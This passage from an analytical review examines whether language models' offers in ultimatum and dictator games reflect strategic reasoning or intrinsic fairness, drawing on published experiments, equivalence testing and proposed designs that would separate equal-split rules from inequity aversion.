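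Kimi K1.5 had the most negative gap of the ten models with the original prompt, but its gap would be about zero with the new one. This counts against the claim that it failed to understand refusal, since the new sentence didn't mention refusal. The comparison is imperfect because repeating the sentence in the dictator prompt might have changed Kimi K1.5's dictator offer too. But the 30-point rise in its ultimatum offer doesn't depend on the dictator game.

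Polachek and colleagues attribute these shifts to sensitivity to wording, and doubt that they show an ability to take human behaviour into account. They point out that most of the models that raised their offers had already offered more than the villagers, so imitating the villagers better would have meant offering less. But the villagers had received advice that probably lowered their offers. Opus 4.1, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi K1.5 all moved to between 35% and 40%, close to what people offer in ordinary ultimatum games. DeepSeek-R1 recalled similar figures in its written reasoning. The sentence may have led these models to rely less on the advice and more on what they had learned about how people play.

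This explanation doesn't fit Sonnet 4.5, whose offers fell from 37% to a uniform 30%. It also doesn't fully account for GPT-4, whose gap was still negative by 11 points. GPT-4 and GPT-4o offered less in the ultimatum game under both wordings, which arguably supports the researchers' own conclusion.

### Stakes, wealth and the missing human gap

To compare the models with the villagers, Polachek and colleagues fitted an equation to each model's ultimatum offers:

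offer = constant + a × ln(sum) + b × wealth + c × emphasis

Here, wealth is 1 if the proposer already has 493 rupees and 0 otherwise, and emphasis is 1 if the prompt repeats the request to respond as a human. Multiplying the sum by ten changes the predicted offer by 2.3 × a. For the villagers, a was −0.020, so each tenfold increase in the sum lowered offers by about 4.6 percentage points. The largest drop among the models was about half that.

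Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller percentage in the ultimatum game each time the sum increased. The researchers suggest that it can take the value of the money into account. But its offers averaged about 1 rupee out of 20, 3 out of 200 and 6 out of 2,000, which are so small that a simpler explanation is possible. A proposer that always offers a few rupees will offer a shrinking percentage as the sum grows, even if the size of the sum has little effect on its offer.

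The villagers are also an unusual standard for how stakes affect offers. Larney and colleagues combined 13 comparisons of ultimatum offers and found that larger differences in stakes hardly tended to produce larger falls in offers. The Indian experiment was an outlier because its largest sum was 1,000 times its smallest, and excluding it would have reversed the slight tendency they found. A model whose ultimatum offers don't fall as the stakes rise may therefore be closer to most people than to the villagers.

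Prior wealth made no significant difference to the villagers' offers, but it lowered the offers of nine models. With the original prompt, GPT-4 offered 13 points less when it already had 493 rupees. That amount is almost 25 times the smallest sum and about 0.25% of the largest. The published dictator averages combine both levels of wealth, so they don't show whether wealth also changed the gap.

A more basic limitation is that Andersen's team never ran a dictator game, so there is no human gap under these instructions to compare with the five negative gaps. The villagers' average ultimatum offer was 19%, nine points below the 28% that people typically give as dictators. Subtracting the second figure from the first would make people, too, appear unable to tell the games apart. Dictators who had received similar advice would probably have given less than 28%, but neither team had people play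 that game.

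## When is a measured gap small enough to count as none?

A gap counts as none when the data rule out every gap large enough to matter. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't by itself rule those gaps out. Hundreds of replies to one prompt can, but only for that prompt, because the gap may change with the wording or the sum being split.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

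In the usual statistical test, researchers check whether the data are compatible with a gap of exactly zero. If so, they call the gap "not significant", even though the data may also be compatible with many other gaps.

In the ten-model comparison by Polachek and colleagues, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 5.8 points when it divided 200 rupees. With 300 replies per game, that gap was clearly different from zero. With only 20 replies per game, and the same averages and variation between replies, the 95% confidence interval (the range of gaps compatible with the data) would have run from −3.6 to 15.2 points. That interval includes zero, so the researchers would have reported no significant difference, but it also includes most of the human range of 12 to 16 points. The result would not have shown that the gap was absent, although Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often interpret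 nonsignificant results that way.

### Testing for equivalence

In an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. She then checks whether the data rule out gaps beyond the margin in either direction. Write m for the margin and SE for the standard error of the gap, which is how much the measured gap would typically vary if she repeated the experiment. For large samples, the offers are equivalent if both of these hold:

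(gap + m) / SE > 1.645

(gap − m) / SE < −1.645

The first test rules out gaps below −m and the second rules out gaps above m, each with a 5% error rate. Both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval, gap ± 1.645 × SE, lies between −m and m. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, a textbook chapter, explains that the interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses only one tail of the distribution.

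With 200,000 rupees to divide, GPT-5.1 offered 48.2% in the ultimatum game (standard error 0.4) and 46.8% in the dictator game (0.7). The gap is 1.4 points, with a standard error of √(0.4² + 0.7²), or 0.8 points, and a 90% interval from 0.1 to 2.7 points. Polachek and colleagues set no margin for equivalence, but with a margin of 5 points the two offers are equivalent, because the whole interval falls within it. The same calculation gives very different results for the other sums.

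| Sum (rupees) | GPT-5.1's offer gap (points) | 90% interval | With a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 2.7 to 5.3 | Undecided |
| 200 | 5.8 | 3.8 to 7.8 | Undecided |
| 2,000 | 29.9 | 27.8 to 32.0 | Larger than the margin |
| 20,000 | 15.1 | 12.4 to 17.8 | Larger than the margin |
| 200,000 | 1.4 | 0.1 to 2.7 | Equivalent |

A gap can differ from zero and still be too small to matter. The 90% interval at 200,000 rupees just excludes zero, although the 95% interval (−0.2 to 3.0) includes it. DeepSeek-R1 at 200 rupees is a clearer case, with a gap of 2.8 points and a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.5. But those 2.8 points were its entire ultimatum offer, so a margin in points isn't enough by itself to decide whether a gap counts as none.

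The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the data. GPT-5.1's gap at 20 rupees counts as none with a margin of 6 points but not with a margin of 5, so anyone who chose the margin afterwards could choose the result. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) warns that too small a margin makes equivalence hard to detect, while too large a margin makes the claim of equivalence meaningless. The human gap is a rough guide. A margin of 5 points is less than half the human gap, whereas with a margin of 15, a model with a typical human gap could count as having none.

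The textbook chapter also recommends setting margins in raw units, such as percentage points, instead of standard deviations. Raw units are especially important for language models because their replies sometimes hardly vary, and dividing a small gap by a tiny standard deviation makes the gap look large.

### Three hundred replies are not three hundred players

The intervals above reflect only the randomness of GPT-5.1's replies to the two wealth prompts, which are nearly identical. Each average combines 300 replies, 150 to each prompt.

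*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such replies as if they came from independent participants. A companion review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), adds that this makes confidence intervals too narrow, and that many findings hold only for one exact wording.

Suppose a researcher tests k wordings and collects n replies per game for each. Let B be the standard deviation of the true gap from one wording to another, and let W be the random variation in the gap within one wording. The standard error of the average gap is then:

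SE = √(B²/k + W²/(k × n))

Collecting more replies per wording shrinks only the second term. If the gap varies a lot between wordings, a researcher who tests only one or two can't estimate the average gap precisely, however many replies she collects.

GPT-5.1's average gap across the five sums was 11.2 points. The 90% interval runs from 10.4 to 12.1 if the only uncertainty is random variation between replies, but from 0.1 to 22.3 if the five sums are treated as a sample of all the sums the researchers might have chosen. The second interval is rough because there were only five sums and they weren't chosen at random.

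*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* tests wording more directly. The researchers wrote 40 versions of each game with the same rules and payoffs but different stories, and gave them to four models. For each model, they used some versions to fit a formula that predicts choices from payoffs, applied it to a version they had held back, and compared it with a formula fitted to that version. They scored the difference from 0 (no difference) to 1. The average was 0.53 in the dictator game and 0.48 in the ultimatum game, but only 0.05 in a choice between lotteries. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the ultimatum game score by 0.09.

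Wording clearly matters in the two bargaining games, but these scores reflect a worst case and aren't in percentage points, so they don't show how far it would move the offer gap. The same researchers found that wording explained only a further 3% to 8% of the variation in choices, on average, across all seven games they studied, but this doesn't measure its effect on the gap either.

Some models' dictator offers vary much more with the prompt than others'. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight models a dictator game in ten neutral wordings, with ten replies to each. They also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an even split throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash's split shifted sharply after small changes in wording, and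 it gave away far more when the prompt said "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". The team didn't run the ultimatum game, so the study doesn't show whether the gap varies too. A wording that raised both offers equally would leave it unchanged.

Collecting only one reply to each of many wordings would be the opposite mistake. Random differences between replies would look like effects of wording, as *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out. A better design uses several wordings, with several replies to each. For each wording, the researcher writes an ultimatum prompt and a dictator prompt that differ only in the rule about refusal, and calculates one gap from the pair.

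Each pair then counts as one observation. Lin's workflow likewise bases sample size on the number of distinct prompts or runs, not on the number of replies. With ten pairs and an average gap of zero, a researcher could claim equivalence within 5 points only if the standard deviation of the gaps was below about 8.6 points. With 20 pairs, the limit would be about 12.9 points.

### What an average can hide

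In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer every time it plays a game with a given sum, as Sonnet 4.5 did at 200 rupees and at 2,000. Its standard errors were therefore zero, yet the gap was −10 points at 200 rupees and +20 at 2,000. Another thousand replies at 200 rupees would not have helped predict the gap at 2,000.

At 20,000 rupees, Sonnet 4.5's dictator offers appear to be evenly split between 20% and 50%, and the split may not be random. The test statistic that Polachek and colleagues report fits exactly 150 replies of each kind. Each wealth prompt also had 150 replies, so the model most likely offered 20% every time under one prompt and 50% every time under the other. In that case, the standard error of its 35% average would not measure randomness.

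The model always offered 30% at that sum in the ultimatum game. If the wealth prompts explain the split, the published gap of −5 points is the average of +10 under one prompt and −20 under the other. Whether the model counts as strategic would then depend on whether the prompt said it already had 493 rupees.

Kimi K1.5's average dictator offer at 200,000 rupees was 25%. It could have offered a quarter every time, or half in half its replies and nothing in the rest. Readers can often tell which from the standard error, because multiplying it by the square root of the number of replies gives the standard deviation. Here that is 1.4 × √300, or about 24 points. The standard deviation would be zero if every offer were a quarter, and 25 points if the offers were split evenly between nothing and half. Kimi K1.5 therefore seems to have mostly switched between giving about half and almost nothing.

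GPT-5.1's ultimatum and dictator offers at 200,000 rupees may have come from different distributions, even though their averages were equivalent. Its dictator average and standard error would fit, for example, 19 replies that gave nothing and 281 that gave half. An equivalence test on the averages would not detect such occasional refusals to share.

Researchers can compare whole distributions instead. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) does this for two other games, partly with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone gives a quarter in one distribution, while in the other half the people give half and the rest give nothing, the averages are equal but the Wasserstein distance is 25 percentage points. Teo also notes that human answers vary because people differ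 from one another, while a model's answers vary at random. A generous group and a selfish group of people can together produce the same distribution as one model that switches between two answers.

### Why the strategic share fails near zero

The strategic share, (U − D) / U, works well when U is large. At the human averages of U = 42% and D = 28%, an error of one percentage point in U changes the share by less than 0.02.

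The share becomes unstable when U is close to zero and D is not. At 200,000 rupees, Kimi K1.5 offered 0.3% in the ultimatum game and 24.8% in the dictator game, so its share was about −82. If its ultimatum offer had been 0.5%, well within sampling error, the share would have been about −49, while the gap would have moved only from −24.5 to −24.3 points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average ultimatum offer at that sum was zero, so its share is undefined.

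Averaging the shares makes the problem worse. The mean of Kimi K1.5's five strategic shares is about −54, mostly because of the sums where it offered almost nothing in the ultimatum game. The share calculated from its average offers is about −6. The share is more dependable for a model such as DeepSeek-R1, whose dictator offer was practically zero, because it stays near 1 however small U is.

### What a study should report

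A reader can judge whether a gap is negligible if the study reports:

- the full distribution of offers in each game, separately for each prompt
- the average offer in each game
- the gap and its confidence interval for every combination of sum, wealth and wording
- how much the gap varies across wordings, and how many wordings the researchers tried
- the equivalence margin, in percentage points, with evidence that the researchers set it in advance

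Ten models and five sums produce 50 gaps, some of which could fall inside or outside the margin by chance. Lin therefore recommends naming a few main comparisons before collecting data and labelling the rest as exploratory. The textbook chapter advises researchers to state the margin with the result and to avoid claiming "no effect". For GPT-5.1, researchers could accurately conclude that the gap at 200,000 rupees, averaged over two prompts that differed only in prior wealth, was smaller than 5 points in either direction.

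## Does a small gap show that a model values fairness?

A small gap isn't enough, because a model that gives nothing in either game also has a gap of zero. The usual argument for fairness therefore relies on the dictator offer as well:

1. The model gives about half when the other player can't refuse.
2. So fear of refusal doesn't explain the gift.
3. So the model values fairness.

The step from 1 to 2 is mostly sound. The step from 2 to 3 works only if fear and fairness are the only reasons to give half, and even people have other reasons. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which includes dictator games for language models, lists altruism, fairness norms and concern for one's self-image as common interpretations of a dictator's gift. There are several more possible explanations when the dictator is a language model.

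### Can fear of refusal affect an offer that nobody can usefully refuse?

The first step depends on the payoffs, which a model may apply incorrectly. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, tested ten publicly downloadable models using an unusual dictator game in which the recipient can reject the offer, but the proposer then keeps the whole pot. A selfish proposer has no reason to worry about rejection and should offer nothing.

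Each model gave about 120 replies. The researchers varied the size of the pot, whether they asked for reasons, and the model's role. The model either advised Player A, played as Player A, or divided the pot directly with the user. The offers below are regression estimates for replies when the model wasn't asked for reasons.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
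|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Some of the written reasons treat rejection as a risk, although the proposer loses nothing in this game if the offer is rejected. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, defended an offer of 40% partly because "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Mistral Small 3.1, playing as an accountant, correctly noted that it would keep the entire pot after a rejection, but still chose 45%, partly to give both sides an incentive to accept. Gemma 3, a Google model, made a similar mistake while offering almost nothing, "betting" that the other player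 would accept something rather than nothing.

The first rival explanation of a small gap is that the model recognises a bargaining problem and gives a familiar answer without working out what a refusal would do. It would then make similar offers whether a refusal would leave the proposer with nothing or have no effect. If the familiar answer is 40% to 50%, as in ultimatum experiments, the model will also look generous in the dictator game.

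Cook and colleagues' wording mentions accepting and rejecting, which may have encouraged the mistake. A prompt in which the other player makes no decision, like Zhang and colleagues' dictator prompt, makes the mistake less likely. With such a prompt, the first inference is reasonable, but only as a claim about which outcomes the rules give the model reason to avoid.

### Half as a focal point

A second possibility is that the model learned an equal-split rule from text. People who write about sharing money often choose half, so a model trained to continue their writing may produce "half" whenever a prompt mentions dividing a sum.

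Early work did not test for this. In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game and the prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that it reproduced human tendencies towards fairness and cooperation. In the dictator game, it was fairer than people.

Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated the dictator experiment, except that they multiplied whatever the model gave away, so a donated dollar could be worth more or less than a dollar to the recipient. This separates three motives that all lead to an even split in the ordinary game.

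Suppose the model gives away a fraction g of its money and the recipient gets m × g. A model that treats half as a focal point, an answer that stands out from the others, gives half whatever m is. A model that wants equal payoffs sets 1 − g = m × g, so it gives g = 1/(1 + m). An altruist, who simply wants the other player to have more, has a reason to give more when m is large. With the square-root formula that Mei and colleagues used, and equal weight on both players, the altruist's best gift is m/(1 + m).

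| Motive | Gift is halved (m = 0.5) | Ordinary game (m = 1) | Gift is tripled (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal point | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal payoffs | 67% | 50% | 25% |
| Altruism, with equal weights | 33% | 50% | 75% |

Dodivers and Rafai found that a focal point explained ChatGPT-3.5's gifts better than fairness did. For ChatGPT-4o, altruism was a better explanation than inequality aversion. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o gave away half as a dictator and would accept $1 out of $100 as a responder. A player who likes the other person to have money and doesn't mind having less than them would do both.

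So two models seem to have given the same answer in the ordinary game for different reasons, and neither reason was a preference for equal payoffs. An offer gap couldn't have revealed this, because the ultimatum and dictator games both normally use a one-to-one exchange rate.

Cook and colleagues ran a different check, called the pie game. One player divides the pot into two parts and the other chooses which part to take, so even a selfish divider should make the parts equal. All eight models they report on divided the pot roughly equally. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 also gave about half in the dictator game, as a model following an equal-split rule would. Gemma 3 divided the pot almost equally in the pie game but gave nothing as a dictator, so it wasn't following that rule.

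If offering half is a quick habit, reasoning through the game might weaken it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models across six games and were less willing to enforce norms. In the table of dictator offers above, the two reasoning versions of Phi 4 gave less than the ordinary version in two of the three roles. But in Inaba and colleagues' experiment, students who were better at overriding a first impulse also gave less as dictators. Generosity that shrinks with reflection may be a habit or a real preference that competes with others.

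### Recall of published experiments

Both games are famous and appear in models' training data, so a model might recognise the game and repeat what players did in published experiments. Accurate recall would produce a normal human gap, as noted for GPT-3.5's advice. Recall would produce a small gap only if the model confused the two games or overstated how generous people are.

There is evidence of the second error. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, gave GPT-4 the instructions from 94 standard dictator experiments and asked it to predict how 1,000 people would choose. Its predicted giving averaged 42.4%, while the real participants gave 30.6%. It correctly predicted clusters at nothing, half and everything, but it predicted that 21.6% of people would give everything, when only 8.5% did.

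The error remained when the researchers looked only at papers that were online before 2021, which GPT-4 could have read, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have been recalling the published averages. Still, a model that tried to play as it thinks people play could give more than 40% as a dictator without valuing fairness.

Researchers disagree about how much recall matters. Cook and colleagues found references to the academic literature in their models' reasoning. Araujo and Uhlig examined the reasons their models gave in the ultimatum game and concluded that copying published responses played "little to no role". References to the literature are evidence of recall, but their absence is only weak evidence against it, because a model can reproduce a familiar answer without mentioning its source.

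Cook and colleagues also tried to disguise the game. In one version, a currency trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. The payoffs match those of their dictator game, but offers were closer to zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. The researchers think the disguise lowered offers at least partly because it made the models rely less on what they had learned about bargaining experiments.

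Alternatively, the disguise may have removed the reason to be fair. Two people dividing a pot may seem to have similar claims to it, but a bank has no obvious claim to a trader's currency. A person who cares about fairness might give a stranger half of a windfall and give the bank nothing. The experiment shows that these models don't pursue equal payoffs in every setting, but it can't distinguish recall from a sense of fairness that depends on who deserves what.

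### Agreeable answers and imaginary money

Developers commonly use human feedback to train models towards answers that people rate highly. Sharing sounds kinder than keeping everything, so this training could favour generous offers. If this explains the generosity, models should give more when the prompt suggests that they are expected to be pleasant or that someone is judging them.

Einwiller and colleagues found something similar when they changed the system prompt in their dictator game. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" had little effect on most models, but long prompts taken from commercial chatbots had a larger effect. DeepSeek's and Grok's prompts made Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini more generous, though Claude's did not change the models' behaviour much. The experiment doesn't identify which part of a long prompt caused the change, so it supports the explanation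 only weakly.

A simple desire to please the user doesn't fit the offers in Cook and colleagues' experiment. When the model advises Player A, the most helpful advice is to offer nothing, and several models came close to that. But when the model divides the pot with the user, a desire to please should lead it to give a lot, and Mistral Small 3.1 gave the user only 16%, compared with 44% for an unnamed Player B. If training explains this, it must have taught the model something less direct than flattery, such as giving answers that would look decent to an outside reader.

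The last rival explanation for a small gap is that a model loses nothing by being generous, because the money is imaginary. This explains why the model doesn't lower its offer towards zero, but not why it offers half. A player with no interest in money would have no reason to prefer one division over another, so something else must determine the offer, such as a habit or a hint in the prompt.

When the models in Einwiller and colleagues' study departed from an even split, they usually favoured the other player. Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave most of the money away, which neither an equal-split rule nor a dislike of inequality explains. Qwen 2.5 7B was an exception and more often kept the larger share. Einwiller and colleagues mention training, a lack of self-interest and the use of fairness as a safe answer as possible causes, but say that these are difficult to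 separate.

### Six models that could be refused

Araujo and Uhlig ran only the ultimatum game, so their results contain no offer gap. But the results do show how unstable an apparently generous offer can be, and what reasons models give for it. The researchers had six models both play and advise, used four sums from $10 to $10,000, and varied whether the responder was a person or another AI.

| Model | Mean offer | Change when the responder was a person (points) | Mean minimum acceptable offer |
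|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +6.8 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | −23.6 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | +27.2 | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.1% | −1.8 (not significant) | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | +6.6 | 46.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.9% | +12.9 | 36.3% |

The DeepSeek model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, shows the effect of the responder most clearly. According to the researchers' most detailed regression, it offered a person about half at every sum. When it played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. When it advised a person playing against an AI, it recommended offering about 10% at every sum.

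An experiment with only human responders would have shown a model that always splits the money equally. The other results rule out a "half each" rule that applies to everyone. They are consistent with both a concern for people that doesn't extend to AIs and an expectation that people refuse low offers while AIs accept them. Dictator offers could help separate these explanations, but they are missing.

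The model's answers as a responder make the second explanation less convincing. When it took the role of the AI receiving the 10% offers, it set a minimum above 10%. If the AI responder had been a copy of the model, it would have refused every 10% offer the model recommended.

Araujo and Uhlig also calculated how much of the attainable payoff the proposers gave up. They assumed that people accept any offer of at least 25%, and that an AI responder uses the same minimum as the model being tested. A proposer facing a person can therefore keep at most 75%. A proposer that offers half keeps 50% and so gives up a third of the attainable payoff. An offer of 20% would be rejected, and the proposer would get nothing.

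Playing for itself, GPT-5 mini gave up about 8% of the attainable payoff against AIs and 60% against people. Llama-3.3-70B gave up more than 96% against both because it offered almost everything to the other player. GPT-5 mini offered people only about 18% on average, so many of its offers fell below the assumed minimum of 25%. A large loss therefore doesn't measure generosity, but it does suggest that neither model was maximising the proposer's payoff. The figure for GPT-5 mini depends heavily on the assumption that everyone accepts 25% and refuses 24%.

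### What the stated reasons are worth

Araujo and Uhlig's models often justified generous offers by the risk of refusal. The models' explanations mostly treated fairness as a way to make acceptance more likely. Some still used the language of fairness when the offer was no longer equal.

In one example, Mistral 7B advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, on the grounds that this would increase the chance of ending up with something. That is poor advice if money is the goal. If the responder accepts an even split 95% of the time, offering one is worth $4.75 on average, while the $9 offer is worth at most $1. Since the stated reason doesn't justify the offer, either the model weighed the risk very badly or something else produced the offer.

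Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations "do not reliably certify" that coherent optimisation produced an offer. In the abstract of another version of the paper, they are less cautious and write that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". The evidence supports the weaker statement, because fear of refusal is common in the explanations but nobody has shown that it caused the offers.

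The same caution applies when a model explains an even split in the dictator game by saying that equality is right. A researcher who dismisses strategic explanations as rhetoric cannot consistently accept moral ones as evidence of motive.

### The case for intrinsic fairness

None of the rival explanations fits every model, and some evidence suggests that the offers are not just a fixed reply to a familiar question. Cook and colleagues built a steering adjustment from pairs of currency-trading prompts that described the model as either "rationally optimizing" or "fair and equitable". When they applied it to the ordinary dictator game, strengthening the selfish direction moved offers towards zero and strengthening the fair one moved them towards half. At extreme settings, steering changed even the offers of Gemma 3, which otherwise gave nothing.

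If "half" were only a memorised response to the wording of the dictator game, an adjustment derived from currency trading shouldn't have affected it so much. These models seem to have some general representation of fair and selfish choices that can influence their offers. But steering can't show how much that representation influences their offers without adjustment.

Training can also change the tendency in a way that carries over to other tasks. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) describes a proof of concept in which retraining a model against a formal description of preferences changed its measured preferences and improved its safety behaviour in areas outside the training. This would be surprising if a model's choices in economic games were unrelated to its other behaviour.

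Cook and colleagues fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula with random noise added, and concluded that most of their models dislike inequality more than people do. For Phi 4, the estimated weight on being ahead (b in the formula used earlier) is about 1.5. Taken literally, a weight above 1 means the model would throw away a dollar just to reduce its lead, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out by assumption.

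The offers can't establish how large the weight on being ahead is. The formula would predict the same offers if the noise were half as large, the weight on being ahead were 1.0, and the weight on being behind were 0.7 instead of 1.8. The data do show that the weight on being ahead is above 0.5, which means that Phi 4 tends to prefer an even split to keeping everything. The formula describes that tendency but adds no evidence about its source.

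A defender of intrinsic fairness can also question the contrast between a learned rule and a real value. People learn to share equally from parents, teachers and stories, and economists don't conclude that their fairness is fake. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* uses a standard formula in which following a norm is itself a preference. For a dictator who gives away a fraction c, when the norm is to give half, it becomes:

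satisfaction = (1 − c) − g × (0.5 − c)², for c below 0.5

Here g is the strength of the person's wish to follow the norm. The best gift is 0.5 − 1/(2g) if g is at least 1. Someone with g = 5 gives 40%, and someone with g = 50 gives 49%. The formula doesn't depend on how the person acquired the norm. The defender asks what else a model that reliably follows the same norm would need before we could say that it values fairness.

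Valuing fairness may require feelings or desires, but offers of money can't show whether a model has them. Cook and colleagues say that language models don't want anything, and use "preference" only to describe how models respond. It makes more sense to ask what that kind of description requires. Having nothing to lose doesn't rule out valuing fairness, since a judge who divides an inheritance between two strangers can still care whether the division is fair.

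The facts a rule responds to matter more than its origin. A model that follows the rule "always say half" gives half even when the recipient's share will be tripled, which leaves the recipient with three times as much as the model. Under the rule "make the payoffs equal", it would give 25% in that case. A model that follows this second rule could reasonably count as valuing fairness, because its offer depends on how much each player ends up with. The first rule matches fairness only when a dollar is worth the same to both players.

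By this standard, a stable learned rule can amount to valuing fairness, but an offer gap of zero is very weak evidence that a model values it. The fair offer is about half in both games, so comparing the two offers doesn't test whether the model adapts when the fair choice changes. ChatGPT-3.5 seems to have failed when the fair choice did change. ChatGPT-4o did better, though it seemed to value the other player's gain rather than equality.

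### Reading the gap together with the dictator offer

The grid below separates dictator offers near zero from those of about a third or more. Its examples come from the experiments already described, and a "small" gap is one that makes no practical difference.

| Dictator offer | Offer gap | Example | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Small | GPT-4 in Mei and colleagues' experiment | The model doesn't need a rejection threat to offer this much. It may value fairness or follow any of the rival rules. |
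| High | Large and positive | GPT-5.1 on average, in Polachek and colleagues' experiment | The model responds to the threat or to something else that differs between the prompts. Part of its giving doesn't depend on the threat. |
| High | Negative | GPT-3.5's advice in Schmidt and colleagues' experiment | The prompts affect the model differently, but the threat of refusal can't explain the direction. Its generosity depends on how the prompt presents the situation. |
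| Low | Small | DeepSeek-R1 | There is no sign of intrinsic fairness. The model may have missed the threat, or expected responders to accept almost anything. |
| Low | Large and positive | Opus 4.1 | The model gives mainly when the other player can refuse. This is the clearest case of strategic fairness, if the prompts otherwise match. |
| Low | Negative | Gemini 1.5 Pro | The model gives little in either game, and slightly less when the other player can refuse. There is no sign of strategic fairness. |

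A model that gives half as a dictator can have a large positive gap only if it offers well over half in the ultimatum game. Some of Araujo and Uhlig's models made such offers, but such a gap would look more like appeasement than fairness.

If a model makes a high dictator offer and the gap is small, removing the other player's power to refuse probably won't reduce its offer much in similar prompts. That prediction could be useful to someone deploying the model, but it doesn't show that the model values fairness, since an equal-split rule could produce the same offers. The prediction becomes unreliable when the payoffs are unequal or the task no longer looks like sharing, as it did when Cook and colleagues turned their dictator game into a currency trade.

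## Which further tests would tell the explanations apart?

Weakening the threat of refusal can expose a selfish proposer, but it can't separate a proposer who values equality from one who follows an equal-split rule, because both offer half whether the threat is strong, weak or absent. To separate them, a test has to make them choose differently. The responder could insist on more than half. Alternatively, the test could make money worth more to one player than to the other, so that splitting it equally no longer gives equal payoffs.

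### What three proposers would do

The table compares a selfish strategist, who cares only about her own payoff, with an inequity-averse proposer and a rule follower who always answers "half". The inequity-averse proposer follows Fehr and Schmidt's formula, with a weight of 0.8 on both being behind and being ahead.

| Condition | Selfish strategist | Inequity-averse proposer | Equal-split rule |
|---|---|---|---|
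| Plain dictator game | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ultimatum game, minimum acceptable offers spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ultimatum game, responder accepts anything | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ultimatum game, responder refuses anything below 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Dictator game, each token worth 3 to the giver and 1 to the recipient | 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

For the inequity-averse proposer, an offer x is worth:

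(1 − x) − 0.8(1 − 2x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, up to half

(1 − x) − 0.8(2x − 1) = 1.8 − 2.6x, above half

The value peaks at an even split, so she gives half in the plain dictator game and in the ordinary ultimatum game, where nobody refuses half. The selfish strategist offers 0.4 in the ordinary ultimatum game, as in the earlier example with the same expectations. In the first two rows, the selfish strategist has an offer gap of 40 points and the other two proposers have a gap of zero. Only the last two rows distinguish those other two proposers from each other.

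### A responder who insists on more than half

Suppose the responder refuses anything below 60%. The selfish strategist offers 60%, because keeping 0.4 is better than the 0 that follows a refusal. The inequity-averse proposer also offers 60%. She ends up 0.2 behind the responder, so the outcome is worth 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.24 to her, which is still more than 0. The rule follower offers half, the responder refuses, and both players get nothing.

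The responder's minimum acceptable offer has to be binding, or the proposer may dismiss it as a bluff. The prompt should therefore state that the responder has already submitted this minimum and can't change it.

The threshold also shouldn't be too high. At 70%, the inequity-averse proposer's value is 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.02, so she would rather be refused. If a is her weight on being behind, the highest threshold she will meet is (1 + a) / (1 + 2a), or 69% for a = 0.8. This limit matters because Cook and colleagues estimate much larger weights for some models, including about 2.1 for Mistral Small 3.1, which puts its limit just under 60%. If that estimate is taken literally, the model would offer half at a threshold of 60% because it dislikes being behind, and would look like a rule follower. A threshold of 55% avoids this problem.

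A model might also answer "60" only because 60 is the most prominent number in the prompt. To check, researchers could tell the model in the dictator game that the recipient hoped for 60% but cannot refuse the offer. A model that gives 60% there too is responding to the number or the wish, not to the power to refuse.

Meeting the threshold would show that the model takes the responder's power into account. The selfish strategist does this too, so the result would not be evidence of fairness.

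### Changing the price of giving

In the last row of the table, a proposer who gives away a fraction g of her tokens keeps 3(1 − g) and the recipient gets g. The payoffs are equal when 3(1 − g) = g, which means g = 0.75. The inequity-averse proposer's value up to that point is:

3(1 − g) − 0.8[3(1 − g) − g] = 0.6 + 0.2g

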